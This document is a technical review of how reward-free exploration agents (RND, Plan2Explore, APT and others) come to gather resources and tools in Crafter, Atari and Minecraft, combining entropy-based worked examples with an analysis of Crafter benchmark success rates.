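# Resource and tool acquisition by exploration agents without task reward in Crafter, Minecraft and Atari

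## Exploration without a task reward, and the three games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Usually a person defines the reward to measure progress on a task, such as points in a video game or the distance a robot has walked. A reward-free agent gets no task reward and learns only from an intrinsic reward, a number it computes from its own experience. This number is typically high when the agent meets something unfamiliar. Researchers use such agents to explore an environment before anyone has chosen a task, or where the task reward is so rare that an agent would hardly ever find it by chance.

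In games, these agents sometimes chop wood, make tools from it, pick up keys, open doors and avoid dying, although their reward isn't defined in terms of any of these. One explanation is that an agent that seeks many different states will tend to acquire resources and stay alive in nearly any environment, because both keep its options open. Another is that the behaviour depends on the particular games and on the state description, meaning the features the intrinsic reward uses to distinguish states. For example, designers put new scenery behind locked doors, so an agent that seeks new scenery will end up with keys. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) lean toward the second explanation in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, where they suggest that curiosity may so often earn points because designers are skilled at guiding players.

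The two readings imply different results in other environments. If the drift toward gathering is general, agents should gather wherever resources widen what they can do, regardless of how their observations are encoded. If it is specific to these games, gathering should vary with the level design and the encoding.

### States, policies and coverage

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, including where it stands, what it carries and what is around it. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The visitation distribution, $p(s)$, is the share of time the agent spends in each state when it follows a policy for a long time. Some papers use a version that gives the near future more weight. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) start from a given state and action and weight the state the agent reaches $\Delta$ steps later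 by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\Delta}$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1.

State coverage is a matter of how many states the agent visits and how evenly. The usual measure of it is the entropy of the visitation distribution:

$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\log p(s)$$

In a game with four rooms, an agent that never leaves the first room has entropy 0. An agent that splits its time equally among all four has the maximum, $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ (using natural logarithms). An agent that spends 70% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others scores 0.94, which is less than the 1.10 of an agent that divides its time equally among three rooms and never enters the fourth. To reach high entropy, an agent therefore has to keep returning to the rooms where it has spent little time, not just visit each room briefly.

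Measuring the entropy of the states an agent visits requires a rule for when two images count as the same state. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) shrank every game image to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels, and treated two images as the same state if the shrunken versions matched. In their examples, the positions of a player, a ball or a skull are still visible after shrinking, but a detail too small to change the brightness level of a coarse pixel would be lost and would not affect their entropy measure.

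### Four intrinsic rewards

The simplest novelty bonus uses visit counts. An agent that has been in a state $n$ times earns $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$ for returning to it. Counts work poorly when states are images, because hardly any image recurs exactly and nearly every count stays at one. Much of the research on intrinsic rewards is about approximating counts for images. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards and sorts them into three families: curiosity (errors or uncertainty in a learned model), entropy (visits to thinly sampled regions) and competency (control over outcomes). The competency family includes empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. Of the four rewards below, three are curiosity methods and the fourth, the nearest-neighbour method APT, is an entropy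 method.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced random network distillation (RND), which uses two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each game image $x$ into a list of arbitrary numbers $f(x)$. The predictor network $\hat f$ is trained to reproduce the target's output on the images the agent has collected so far. The agent's reward for arriving at an image is the predictor's error, $\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\|^2$. This error is small for images like those in the training data and large for unfamiliar ones, so the bonus fades as the agent collects similar images. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. The predictor could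 in principle learn to copy the target perfectly on every input, which would remove the bonus even for images the agent had never seen, but this did not happen with ordinary gradient descent.

The reward in prediction-error curiosity depends on both the agent's action and what it observes. In the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, a network $\phi$ compresses each image into features, and a second network, $f$, predicts the next image's features from the current image and the chosen action. The reward is the squared error, $\|f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\|^2$. It is computed for each transition, so the agent can earn more reward in a familiar room by trying an action whose outcome $f$ predicts wrongly. The reward fades once $f$ can predict what follows the action.

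However, no model can learn to predict some outcomes. The standard thought experiment is the noisy TV, in which an agent watching random static keeps earning reward for its prediction errors forever but learns nothing. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) explains that if the reward is the surprise of the next state, its average even with a perfect model equals the entropy of the next state given the current state and action, which is zero only where the outcome is certain. RND is much less vulnerable to this problem because its prediction target is a fixed function of the image, so there is always a right answer to learn.

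Much depends on the features $\phi$. Burda and colleagues tried raw pixels, a fixed random network, a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses images and rebuilds them) and inverse-dynamics features. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to guess which action led from one image to the next. They tend to keep what the agent can affect and may lose the rest. Curiosity with these features is often called ICM, for Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

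Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, go at entropy directly. Their method, Active Pre-Training or APT, encodes each image as a point $z$ in a space of $n$ dimensions and measures how far that point lies from its $k$ nearest neighbours, $z_1$ to $z_k$, in a sample of stored experience:

$$r = \log\Big(1+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|z-z_j\|^{n}\Big)$$

When the neighbours are very close, the reward is $\log 1$, which is zero, and when a point is isolated, the reward is large. Summed over the sample, the reward estimates the entropy of the visited states, so an agent that maximises it increases something close to the $H$ of the four-room example. The encoder gets two slightly shifted or recoloured copies of one image and learns to place them near each other and away from other images. The reward shrinks as the agent's visits crowd a neighbourhood, whether or not anything there has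 become predictable. Random static could keep producing reward if the encoder happened to spread the frames apart.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) argues that ordinary curiosity methods score a state only after the agent has reached it, when it is no longer new. Its agent, Plan2Explore, learns a world model, a network that predicts how its compressed representation of the environment changes with each action, and trains its exploration policy on imagined sequences inside that model. To reward steps the agent has not yet taken, Plan2Explore uses five small networks that each predict the features of the next image from the same model state and action. The reward is the variance of their predictions. The networks start with different random weights and train on the data in different orders, so their predictions differ for unfamiliar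 steps and converge as those steps become familiar. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) had already proposed this variance as an intrinsic reward.

The variance stands in for expected information gain, the amount the agent can expect to learn from a step. With $h$ for the features of the next image and $w$ for the unknown parameters of the correct model, the gain is

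$$I(h;w\mid s,a) = H(h\mid s,a) - H(h\mid w,s,a)$$

that is, the total uncertainty about what comes next, minus the part that would remain for someone who already knew the rules. Sekar and colleagues assume a fixed amount of noise in every prediction. The second term is then a constant, and to raise the gain is simply to seek out steps on which the networks disagree. In front of the noisy TV all five networks end up predicting the same average picture. The disagreement goes to zero and the reward with it, although the next frame is as unpredictable as ever.

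The bonus may not fade during training as fully as these descriptions suggest. Mohamed and colleagues point out that the RND and ICM bonuses tend to zero as the agent covers the states, and they propose a reward that does not, which favours states and actions that give little information about where the agent will be later. But Burda and colleagues divide the RND bonus by a running estimate of how much the returns vary, and Liu and Abbeel divide theirs by a running mean. A bonus that shrinks everywhere is therefore scaled back up, and the agent is steered by which states give a larger bonus than others at that moment.

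### Death and the return

An agent does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the return, the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much an agent values future rewards. A bonus 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value with $\gamma = 0.99$, but about 61% with $\gamma = 0.999$. This matters when an agent would have to pick up an item long before the item helps it reach anything new.

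An episode ends when the player dies or time runs out. An episodic return stops there, so an agent that dies loses any bonus it could still have collected. A non-episodic return continues past death into the next life. Suppose staying in a safe area yields 4 more units of bonus, while a risky jump succeeds one time in three and leads to a place that yields 9. If the jump fails, the agent dies and starts again, and the new life yields 3. Under an episodic return, the jump is worth 1/3 × 9 = 3 on average, so the agent stays. Under a non-episodic return, the new life counts too, which raises the average to 3 + 2/3 × 3 = 5, so the agent jumps.

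Whether the agent receives an end-of-episode signal matters a good deal when testing if agents protect themselves without a reason to. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues warn that this signal leaks information about the task. In some Atari games, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Under an episodic return, any intrinsic reward that is always positive has partly the same effect, and one that is always negative pushes the agent to end the game quickly. They therefore removed the signal, which made death "just another transition" that the agent has reason to avoid only if what follows is dull.

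### Crafter, Atari and Minecraft

Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that simplifies Minecraft for research. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. At each step the agent receives one small colour image. The upper part shows the terrain around the player, four cells to the east and west and three to the north and south. The lower part shows the inventory, which lists levels of health, food, water and rest, followed by materials and tools. The agent can see what it is carrying only through this image, which changes as soon as it gains an item such as a pickaxe. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) counts 18 possible textures in the terrain part and 16 in the inventory part, so nearly half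 of the textures represent the player's condition and belongings.

Crafter has 17 actions. The agent can do nothing, move in four directions, interact with whatever is in front of it, sleep, place one of four things (stone, table, furnace, sapling) or make one of six tools (a pickaxe or a sword, in wood, stone or iron). An action has no effect if the agent doesn't meet its requirements. Food, water and rest run down over time, and the agent starts to lose health when any of them reaches zero. Zombies roam the grassland, in larger numbers at night. Skeletons shoot arrows in the caves, and lava kills the agent. An episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

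The tools form a technology tree. The player makes a table from wood, then uses more wood beside the table to make a pickaxe that can collect stone. Stone and wood make a stone pickaxe, which can collect iron. Stone also makes a furnace. With wood, coal and iron, a player near a table and a furnace can make an iron pickaxe, the only tool that can collect a diamond. Hafner lists 22 achievements, from collecting a sapling to collecting a diamond. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the dependencies as up to eight levels deep. Many newer experiments use Craftax-Classic, a reimplementation with the same rules that runs about 250 times faster.

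Crafter has two official benchmarks, one in which agents receive a reward for achievements and one in which they must do without. Both allow a million steps and record, for each achievement, the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked it. The overall score combines these success rates $s_i$ in a way that favours breadth:

$$S = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\log(1+s_i)\Big)-1$$

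Raising the success rate on one achievement from 0% to 1% adds 0.69 to the sum inside the brackets, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds about 0.05. An agent that makes a stone sword once in a hundred episodes therefore gains far more than one that perfects its wood-gathering, and small differences in score can come from very rare events.

The Atari benchmark consists of about 54 old video games. The agent works from the screen image, can make the same moves as the original player, and in many games has several lives before the game starts over. The score is the usual task reward. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and losing the last life restores the whole wall. Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game whose first level has 24 rooms full of deadly obstacles, with keys that open doors, and even a very good player goes hundreds of steps between rewards.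 Hafner notes that the games are nearly deterministic, so an agent can come close to memorising a sequence of moves, which Crafter prevents by generating new worlds.

Minecraft is a three-dimensional open world with randomly generated terrain that the player can dig up and rebuild. It has far more materials, tools and monsters than Crafter. The player sees the world through a first-person camera and carries items in an inventory, most of which is out of view during ordinary play. Turning the camera changes almost every pixel without changing the world, so an agent rewarded for unfamiliar images can collect reward just by looking around. The game is also slow to simulate. Matusch and colleagues recorded 12 million frames per agent in Minecraft's Treechop task, which rewards collecting wood, compared with 100 million in each of their Atari games.

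### What to compare the agents with

An agent trained without task reward will collect some wood by accident, because any agent acting in Crafter will sometimes face a tree and choose the action that collects wood. To isolate the effect of the intrinsic reward, the agent should therefore be compared with one that picks every action at random in the same game for the same number of steps. This baseline is easy to beat. Random moves largely cancel out and keep the agent near its starting point, so any policy that walks in one direction for a while will pass more trees and lakes, whatever its reason for walking. Extra wood is therefore weak evidence that the intrinsic reward made the difference. Extra stone tools would be stronger evidence, since making one takes several actions in the right order, which very rarely happens by accident.

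Agents that train on the game score or on milestones can't show what agents acquire without task reward, however well they play. Crafter's own reward gives a point for the first wood of an episode, so an agent that learns from that reward and collects wood has learned its task. The tunnels, bridges and night shelters that Hafner describes come from such an agent. Mixed rewards also rule out the best Montezuma's Revenge player in the RND paper by Burda and colleagues, which learned from the game score as well as the novelty bonus. Keller and colleagues' agents explored Craftax-Classic on intrinsic reward alone, but the reported scores belong to separate policies, which trained on predicted task reward inside the world model that the exploration had produced. Those scores measure how useful the collected experience was for learning the task, and the explorers themselves may have acquired far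 fewer resources and tools.

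## How an item or a tool adds reachable states

*Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) describes a state in these games as a factored state, a list with one value for each thing that can vary. In a game with items, the list includes the agent's position, its inventory and the changes it has made to the world, such as a door it has opened. Two moments count as the same state only if every value matches, so an agent in a doorway with a key is in a different state from an agent there without one.

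An item can add reachable states in two ways. First, holding it changes the inventory, which creates a new state if the state description includes the inventory. This applies to any item the agent can pick up, even a useless one. Second, depending on what the item does in the game, it may let the agent enter a place or take an action that requires it, and all the states that follow then become reachable.

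### Coverage as a formal objective

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, turned even coverage into an objective an agent can optimise. Write $d_\pi$ for the visitation distribution of a policy $\pi$, in the version that gives the near future more weight. The agent should find the policy for which this distribution has the highest entropy:

$$\max_\pi H(d_\pi)$$

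The formula has no term for items. If the agent ends up carrying one, it is because some of the states it has to spread its time over include the item.

The agent can't pick any distribution it likes, because time in a state has to come from somewhere. Hazan and colleagues state this as a constraint. In slightly different notation, it is

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{x}\sum_{b} d_\pi(x)\,\pi(b\mid x)\,P(s\mid x,b)$$

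Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability that a run begins in $s$, $\pi(b\mid x)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $b$ in state $x$, and $P(s\mid x,b)$ is the probability that this action leads to $s$. The left side is the time spent in $s$. The first term on the right covers runs that begin in $s$, and the second covers arrivals from other states. If no action takes the agent into a locked room unless it holds a tool, the agent must reach a state in which it holds the tool before it can spend time in the room.

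The worked example below ignores most of these constraints. It assumes the agent can choose how much time it spends in each reachable state, for instance because it can put an item back or start again. Entropy is then highest when the agent divides its time evenly, with a maximum of $\log N$ for $N$ states. We can therefore work out how long the agent holds an item by counting states.

### A tool that opens a larger room

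Suppose a room of 10 cells contains a tool and has a door to a second room of 90 cells. The agent can pass through the door only while carrying the tool. It can therefore be in any of 10 cells without the tool or any of 100 cells with it, for a total of 110 states. An agent that spends equal time in each state holds the tool 100/110 of the time, or about 91%.

To see where the incentive comes from, let $\alpha$ be the share of time the agent holds the tool, and suppose it spreads its time evenly within each group of states. Then

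$$H(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\log 10 + \alpha\log 100 + h(\alpha)$$

where $h(\alpha) = -\alpha\log\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)$ is the entropy the agent gains by dividing its time between the two groups. An agent that never touches the tool scores $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. One that always carries it scores $\log 100 \approx 4.61$, and the best mixture scores $\log 110 \approx 4.70$. Nearly all of the gain comes from having the tool, and very little from sometimes putting it back. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) does a similar calculation for one new state at a time, and also notes that entropy can never exceed the logarithm of the number of states visited.

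The assumption that the agent can freely choose how to spend its time isn't very demanding here, because even an agent that could never put the tool down could wait before picking it up. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first ten steps of a run carry about 9% of the total weight, so if the agent walks around the small room for ten steps before taking the tool, the states without the tool get roughly the right share of the weight.

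This matters more where choices are permanent. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a three-state example in which one opening action would reveal an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximises state entropy instead goes to a random state, which reveals nothing, and stays there. Such a policy can score well because the state distribution $d_\pi$ pools many possible runs, so ending in different states in different runs counts as coverage even if each run visits very few.

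The same thing would happen with tools. Suppose the agent must choose permanently between a tool that opens 30 cells and one that opens 90. Leaving aside the starting room, an agent maximizing entropy would take the first tool in a quarter of runs and the second in three quarters. An agent trying to keep as many cells reachable as possible would take the second every time.

### Useless items and large worlds

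If the tool is replaced with a trinket that opens nothing and the larger room is removed, the agent can be in any of 10 cells, with or without the trinket, which makes 20 states. Covering those states evenly means holding the trinket 50% of the time. If the state description leaves out the inventory, there are only 10 states, and the agent has no reason to pick the trinket up.

The agent still seeks out the useful tool when the description leaves out the inventory. It then distinguishes 100 cells, 90 of which are behind the door. To cover the cells evenly, it has to spend 90% of its time in the larger room, where it is always carrying the tool, even though its reward does not directly measure whether it has the tool.

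The result for the trinket also changes if the description includes where the agent has left it. The trinket can then be in the agent's hands or on any of the 10 cells, and the agent can be in 10 places for each of these 11 possibilities, which makes 110 states. The agent is holding the trinket in only 10 of them, so it holds the trinket 9% of the time. An agent with this description has a reason to keep moving the trinket around but hardly any to hold on to it.

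In a large world, holding a tool can matter more than the area it opens. Suppose the tool is in a region of 10,000 cells and opens the same 90-cell room. There are 10,000 states without the tool and 10,090 with it, so an agent that covers them evenly holds the tool about half the time, as with the trinket. The tool adds about 0.70 to the maximum entropy, and 0.69 of that comes from doubling the number of states. If the agent's state description leaves out the inventory, the tool adds less than 0.01, so the agent gains almost nothing from acquiring it.

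Several items multiply the number of states further. Colaço Carr and colleagues use a small grid world called FourRooms, with one tool in each room and a yes-or-no variable for whether the agent has picked it up. The four variables give 16 combinations for every position, so the agent has all four tools in one sixteenth of the states. An agent that spent equal time in every state would have all four tools about 6% of the time, the same share as having none.

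An agent may not learn to collect tools even when many states involve them. Colaço Carr and colleagues tested three algorithms that reward an agent for learning a set of behaviours that lead to different states. The agent learned 16 behaviours, which it could make different by walking to different places. When the researchers changed the reward so that particular behaviours had to control particular tools, the number of distinct states the agent could reach by chaining behaviours together rose by a factor of between 2.7 and 5.3. This shows that an agent can satisfy a reward for variety by changing its position, while leaving most combinations of items unexplored. It doesn't test Hazan and colleagues' objective, because the original algorithms don't maximise state entropy directly.

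### A key that the door uses up

The 91% figure depends on the door letting the agent through only while it carries the tool. Suppose instead that the item is a key, that opening the door uses it up, and that the door then stays open. There are 10 states before the agent takes the key, 10 while it holds the key with the door shut, and 100 after it opens the door. An agent that visits all 120 states equally often would hold the key 8% of the time (10/120).

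The agent has as much reason to fetch this key as it had to fetch the tool, since the same 90 cells lie behind the door, but it has hardly any reason to keep the key. If it opens the door almost as soon as it has the key, it misses most of the 10 states in which it holds the key, which lowers its maximum entropy from $\log 120$ to about $\log 110$, a loss of less than 0.09. The keys in Montezuma's Revenge are of this kind, and Burda and colleagues point out that the agent must save keys it could use sooner on easier doors to finish the first level.

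A key that is not used up when it opens the door gives a result in between. Suppose the door stays open, the agent can put the key away, and the state description records whether the agent is carrying the key but not where the key is otherwise. There are then 20 states with the door shut and 200 with it open, and the agent holds the key in half of them. Once the door is open, the key only doubles the number of states, as a trinket would.

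So maximising coverage rewards an agent for acquiring an item on the way to new states, but rewards keeping it only where it stays necessary, as with the tool that the agent must carry to be in the larger room. With the same entropy objective, an agent can hold a useful item 91%, 50% or 8% of the time, depending on what the game does with the item after its first use.

### Lasting and fading attraction

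These percentages describe an agent that has reached a fixed entropy target. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm works toward that target by building a mixture of policies. It estimates how often the current mixture visits each state, gives higher rewards to less-visited states, trains a new policy on those rewards and adds it to the mixture with a small weight. At the start of each run, the finished agent draws one policy from the mixture and follows it throughout. In the two-room example, some policies might stay in the small room while others fetch the tool, and the 91% would be an average over the whole mixture.

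Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, explain why the averaging is necessary. If the reward for each state is fixed, at least one best policy always takes the same action in a given state, and such a policy generally won't spread its time evenly across states. Once it has visited the neglected states, the next round of training favours others. In their small grid world, training without averaging swung between the left and right halves of the map. An agent in the two-room example could similarly swing between carrying the tool and leaving it alone.

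A novelty bonus has no target of this sort. Lee and colleagues argue that in a deterministic game the bonus must eventually fade everywhere. Once it has, it no longer influences what the agent does. In *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) found that agents rewarded by RND or by ICM, the prediction-error method, explored a grid world of linked rooms well at first but got worse once they were familiar with all the states. An agent that maximised a form of entropy was more stable.

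A count bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ in the 110-state example shows the difference. After 11,000 evenly spread steps, the agent has visited each state 100 times and the bonus is 0.1 everywhere. If the agent then spends 1,000 steps in the small room without the tool, the bonus there falls to 0.07, which gives it a clear reason to pick up the tool again. After 1.1 million steps, the bonus is 0.01 everywhere, and another 1,000 steps without the tool lower it by only half a percent. Dividing the bonus by a running estimate of its size, as some methods do, makes the numbers larger but does not change the half-percent difference.

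With an entropy target, the reward depends on the agent's current behavior. If the agent starts spending 99% of its time without the tool, the reward $-\log d_\pi(s)$ is 9.2 for each state with the tool and 2.3 for each state without it, and this gap is as large after a million steps as at the start of training.

With some entropy-based methods, this pressure fades. Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, use a nearest-neighbour reward much like APT's, and note that it would shrink to zero as the agent collects more similar states. By contrast, *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes an early agent, Dyna-Q+, whose bonus for a state grew with the time since its last visit. Such a bonus could send an agent back for the tool repeatedly.

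Lee and colleagues argue that prediction-error methods roughly maximise the entropy of the states visited over the whole of training, though the final policy may cover few of them. An agent might therefore gather many items during training and ignore them by the end. Crafter's success rates cover all training episodes, so they can't by themselves show whether the agent kept gathering items.

### Why long tool chains are hard to find

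The example so far assumes that the agent knows which states it can reach. But before it first picks up the tool, it has seen only the 10 cells of the small room, so the other 100 states add nothing to a bonus computed from its observations. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* calls intrinsic rewards in general reactive, because they can't direct an agent to something it has never observed. The agent has to pick up the tool by accident first, or have a model that predicts doing so will lead to something interesting.

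When an agent has to get several tools in sequence by chance, the probabilities multiply. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) breaks down the route to the game's first key into five steps: going down a ladder, down a rope and down a second ladder, jumping over a skull, and climbing a third ladder. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of completing each step, and random play gets it about once in half a million steps. The paper also uses a simpler test in which each of $N$ steps has one correct action and one that sends the agent back to the start. Random play needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to reach the end, or about a million for $N = 20$.

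A long chain of tools can account for nearly all the states in a game and still be almost impossible to complete by chance. Suppose an agent can reach 10 cells with no tools, 100 with the first tool, 1,000 with the first two, and 10,000 with all three. These add up to 11,110 states, and 90% of them require all three tools. If the agent gets each tool by accident once in 1,000 attempts, it will get all three in a row once in a billion.

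An intrinsic reward can make this much easier by rewarding the agent for each link separately. Once the agent finds the first tool by chance, it learns from the bonus for the new states to get that tool reliably, and it can look for the second from there. Three links then take about 3,000 attempts. Salimans and Chen got a similar improvement by starting their agent near the end of a recorded human game and gradually moving the starting point backwards, which reduced the time to learn $N$ steps from exponential to roughly $N^2$. Their agent learned from the game score, so the result is evidence about the difficulty of chains but not about what a reward-free agent would collect.

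A novelty bonus can lead an agent along a chain of items only if each step produces something the agent registers as new. Some items are useful only as ingredients for a later tool. If the state description includes the inventory, getting such an ingredient earns a bonus. Otherwise it earns nothing, and the agent has to get both the ingredient and the tool by luck in a single sequence. Including the inventory may therefore matter most in the middle of a chain, even when the final tool opens a huge area. Crafter's tools form such a chain, and a player needs several of the materials mainly to make something else.

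Even with a bonus at every link in the chain, the agent has to get back to where it left off. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) point out that agents with intrinsic rewards find new states through random variation in their actions, and that the same variation can stop them from returning. They call this derailment. For example, if a tool takes 200 precise steps to reach, an agent that acts at random 1% of the time completes them without a random action on only 13% of attempts.

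They describe a second problem, detachment, which arises because the bonus fades. In their example, an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of one, then switches to the other by chance and explores all of it. The route back to the unexplored half of the first maze no longer carries a bonus, so the agent may never return. An agent could abandon a half-finished tool chain in the same way, because the early steps stop earning a bonus before it has discovered what the later ones lead to.

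To find the next link, the agent has to try the right action in the right state, so visiting every known state isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore maximise the entropy of state-action pairs, which gives the agent a reason to try each action in each state. They collected 8,000 samples in the linked-room world and trained policies on them for various goals. On the goal where the resulting policy did worst, its average score was 0.87 of the best possible when the exploring agent had covered state-action pairs, and 0.41 when it had covered only states.

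An agent with a model of its environment can plan its way to some states it would otherwise reach only by accident. When the environment is unknown, Hazan and colleagues' planner counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. It treats any state with too few tries as if it carried the highest possible reward, sends the agent there and has it take the action it has tried least. The number of runs required grows polynomially with the number of states, so a chain's length alone doesn't make it exponentially hard for this planner. But the planner needs separate counts for every state, and 20 yes-or-no items give about a million combinations for each position.

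Agents that learn from images have to generalise instead. Plan2Explore, which explores inside a learned world model, can seek out an action it has never tried if its networks predict different results for it. However, the networks have no examples of what an unfamiliar tool does, and their predictions may not differ more for the one action that makes the tool than for many others that achieve nothing.

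*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared human players with agents in a game whose achievements form a tree. For each reward, 13 agents were trained for a million steps. Adults scored higher than the agents rewarded for entropy or information gain on all five measures of exploration, including how deep into the tree they got. Part of the gap may come from better exploration, but adults, unlike the agents, also start the game knowing what tools such as an axe are for.

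## Crafter: gathering materials and making tools

Hafner measured how far agents progress through Crafter's tool chain without task reward, from collecting wood to placing a table, making a wooden pickaxe and collecting stone. RND and Plan2Explore each trained for a million steps with ten random seeds, and Hafner compared them with an agent that chose every action at random. RND kept its default settings for Atari. Plan2Explore used the world model and settings of DreamerV2, which Hafner also trained on Crafter's own reward. DreamerV2's results therefore show roughly what the same world model and settings can achieve in a million steps when achievements earn reward, although Plan2Explore also differed in using a non-episodic return.

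The table lists the percentage of training episodes in which each agent unlocked a given achievement at least once. It leaves out two achievements for eating and two for fighting, each of which both reward-free agents unlocked in less than 1% of episodes.

| Achievement | Random actions | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2 (task reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 86.6 |
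| Plant sapling | 44.6 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 84.4 |
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 92.7 |
| Place table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 85.7 |
| Make wooden pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 59.6 |
| Make wooden sword | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 40.2 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42.7 |
| Place stone | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 29.0 |
| Collect coal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14.7 |
| Place furnace | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
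| Make stone sword | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Collect iron or diamond, make iron tools (each) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drink water | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 80.0 |
| Wake up | 93.6 | 7.8 | 47.8 | 92.8 |
| Crafter score | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 |

The reward-free agents collected wood in about half their episodes and placed a table in about one in six. RND made a wooden pickaxe in one episode in 40, and Plan2Explore in one in 30. They collected stone in roughly one episode in 200 and coal in one in 1,000.

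### From wood to stone

RND collected wood twice as often as the random agent, placed a table almost four times as often and made a wooden pickaxe about eight times as often. Plan2Explore made the pickaxe eleven times as often as the random agent. The extra wood alone is weak evidence that the intrinsic reward had an effect, but the gap over the random agent is wider for the later steps of placing a table and making a pickaxe.

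An agent can't make a pickaxe without first placing a table in the same episode. Dividing the pickaxe rate by the table rate therefore gives the share of table-placing episodes in which the agent went on to make a pickaxe. The same division works for the other steps:

| Share of episodes that went on to the next step (%) | Random actions | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2 (task reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
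| From wood to table | 18 | 34 | 35 | 92 |
| From table to wooden pickaxe | 7 | 15 | 20 | 70 |
| From wooden pickaxe to stone | below 20 | 24 | 15 | 72 |

The shares for stone are rough because the rates behind them are small. The random agent's stone rate rounds to 0.0%, but it made a pickaxe so rarely that it could still have collected stone in up to a fifth of the episodes in which it made one.

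The reward-free agents were at least about twice as likely as the random agent to go from wood to a table and from a table to a pickaxe, but they showed no clear difference in going from a pickaxe to stone. The higher shares suggest that the intrinsic reward does more than bring agents to trees. They don't prove that the agents learned to make pickaxes, because a pickaxe takes more wood after the table is built, and an agent that passes more trees is more likely to have some left when it happens to choose the right action.

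A wooden sword has the same requirements as a wooden pickaxe, but it only helps in fights, while the pickaxe gives access to stone. An agent that acquired tools for what they make possible should make more pickaxes than swords. RND made a pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes and a sword in 2.6%, and Plan2Explore made each in 3.3%. DreamerV2 made the pickaxe considerably more often than the sword. Hafner recorded 100 games by five practised human players, who made the pickaxe in every game and the sword in 45%.

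One would expect these equal rates if the reward came from a new icon in the inventory, or if the agents just tried actions beside a table. But the agents may also have shown no preference for pickaxes because they had hardly ever mined stone, and so had little chance to learn what a pickaxe is good for. PPO, a standard algorithm that Hafner trained on the task reward, collected stone in only 3% of episodes and also made the two tools about equally often (21.1% and 20.1%).

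The reward-free agents collected and planted fewer saplings than the random agent. This is some evidence against the idea that exploration makes agents gather whatever they can, particularly since a planted sapling eventually provides food. Saplings come from grass, so an agent that stays near its starting point still has many chances to collect one. The reward-free agents may have spent less time on grass, or saplings may have stopped being novel early in training. A plant also takes many hundreds of steps to ripen, so the benefit of planting one is delayed.

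Agents almost never get as far as making stone tools. To make a stone pickaxe, an agent must have wood and stone while standing near a table. Trees grow in forests and stone lies in the mountains, so the agent has to carry stone back to its table or bring enough wood to place another one. Even DreamerV2, which collected stone in 42.7% of episodes, made a stone pickaxe in only 0.2%. The reward-free agents' scores of zero are therefore weak evidence about what exploration could achieve with more training.

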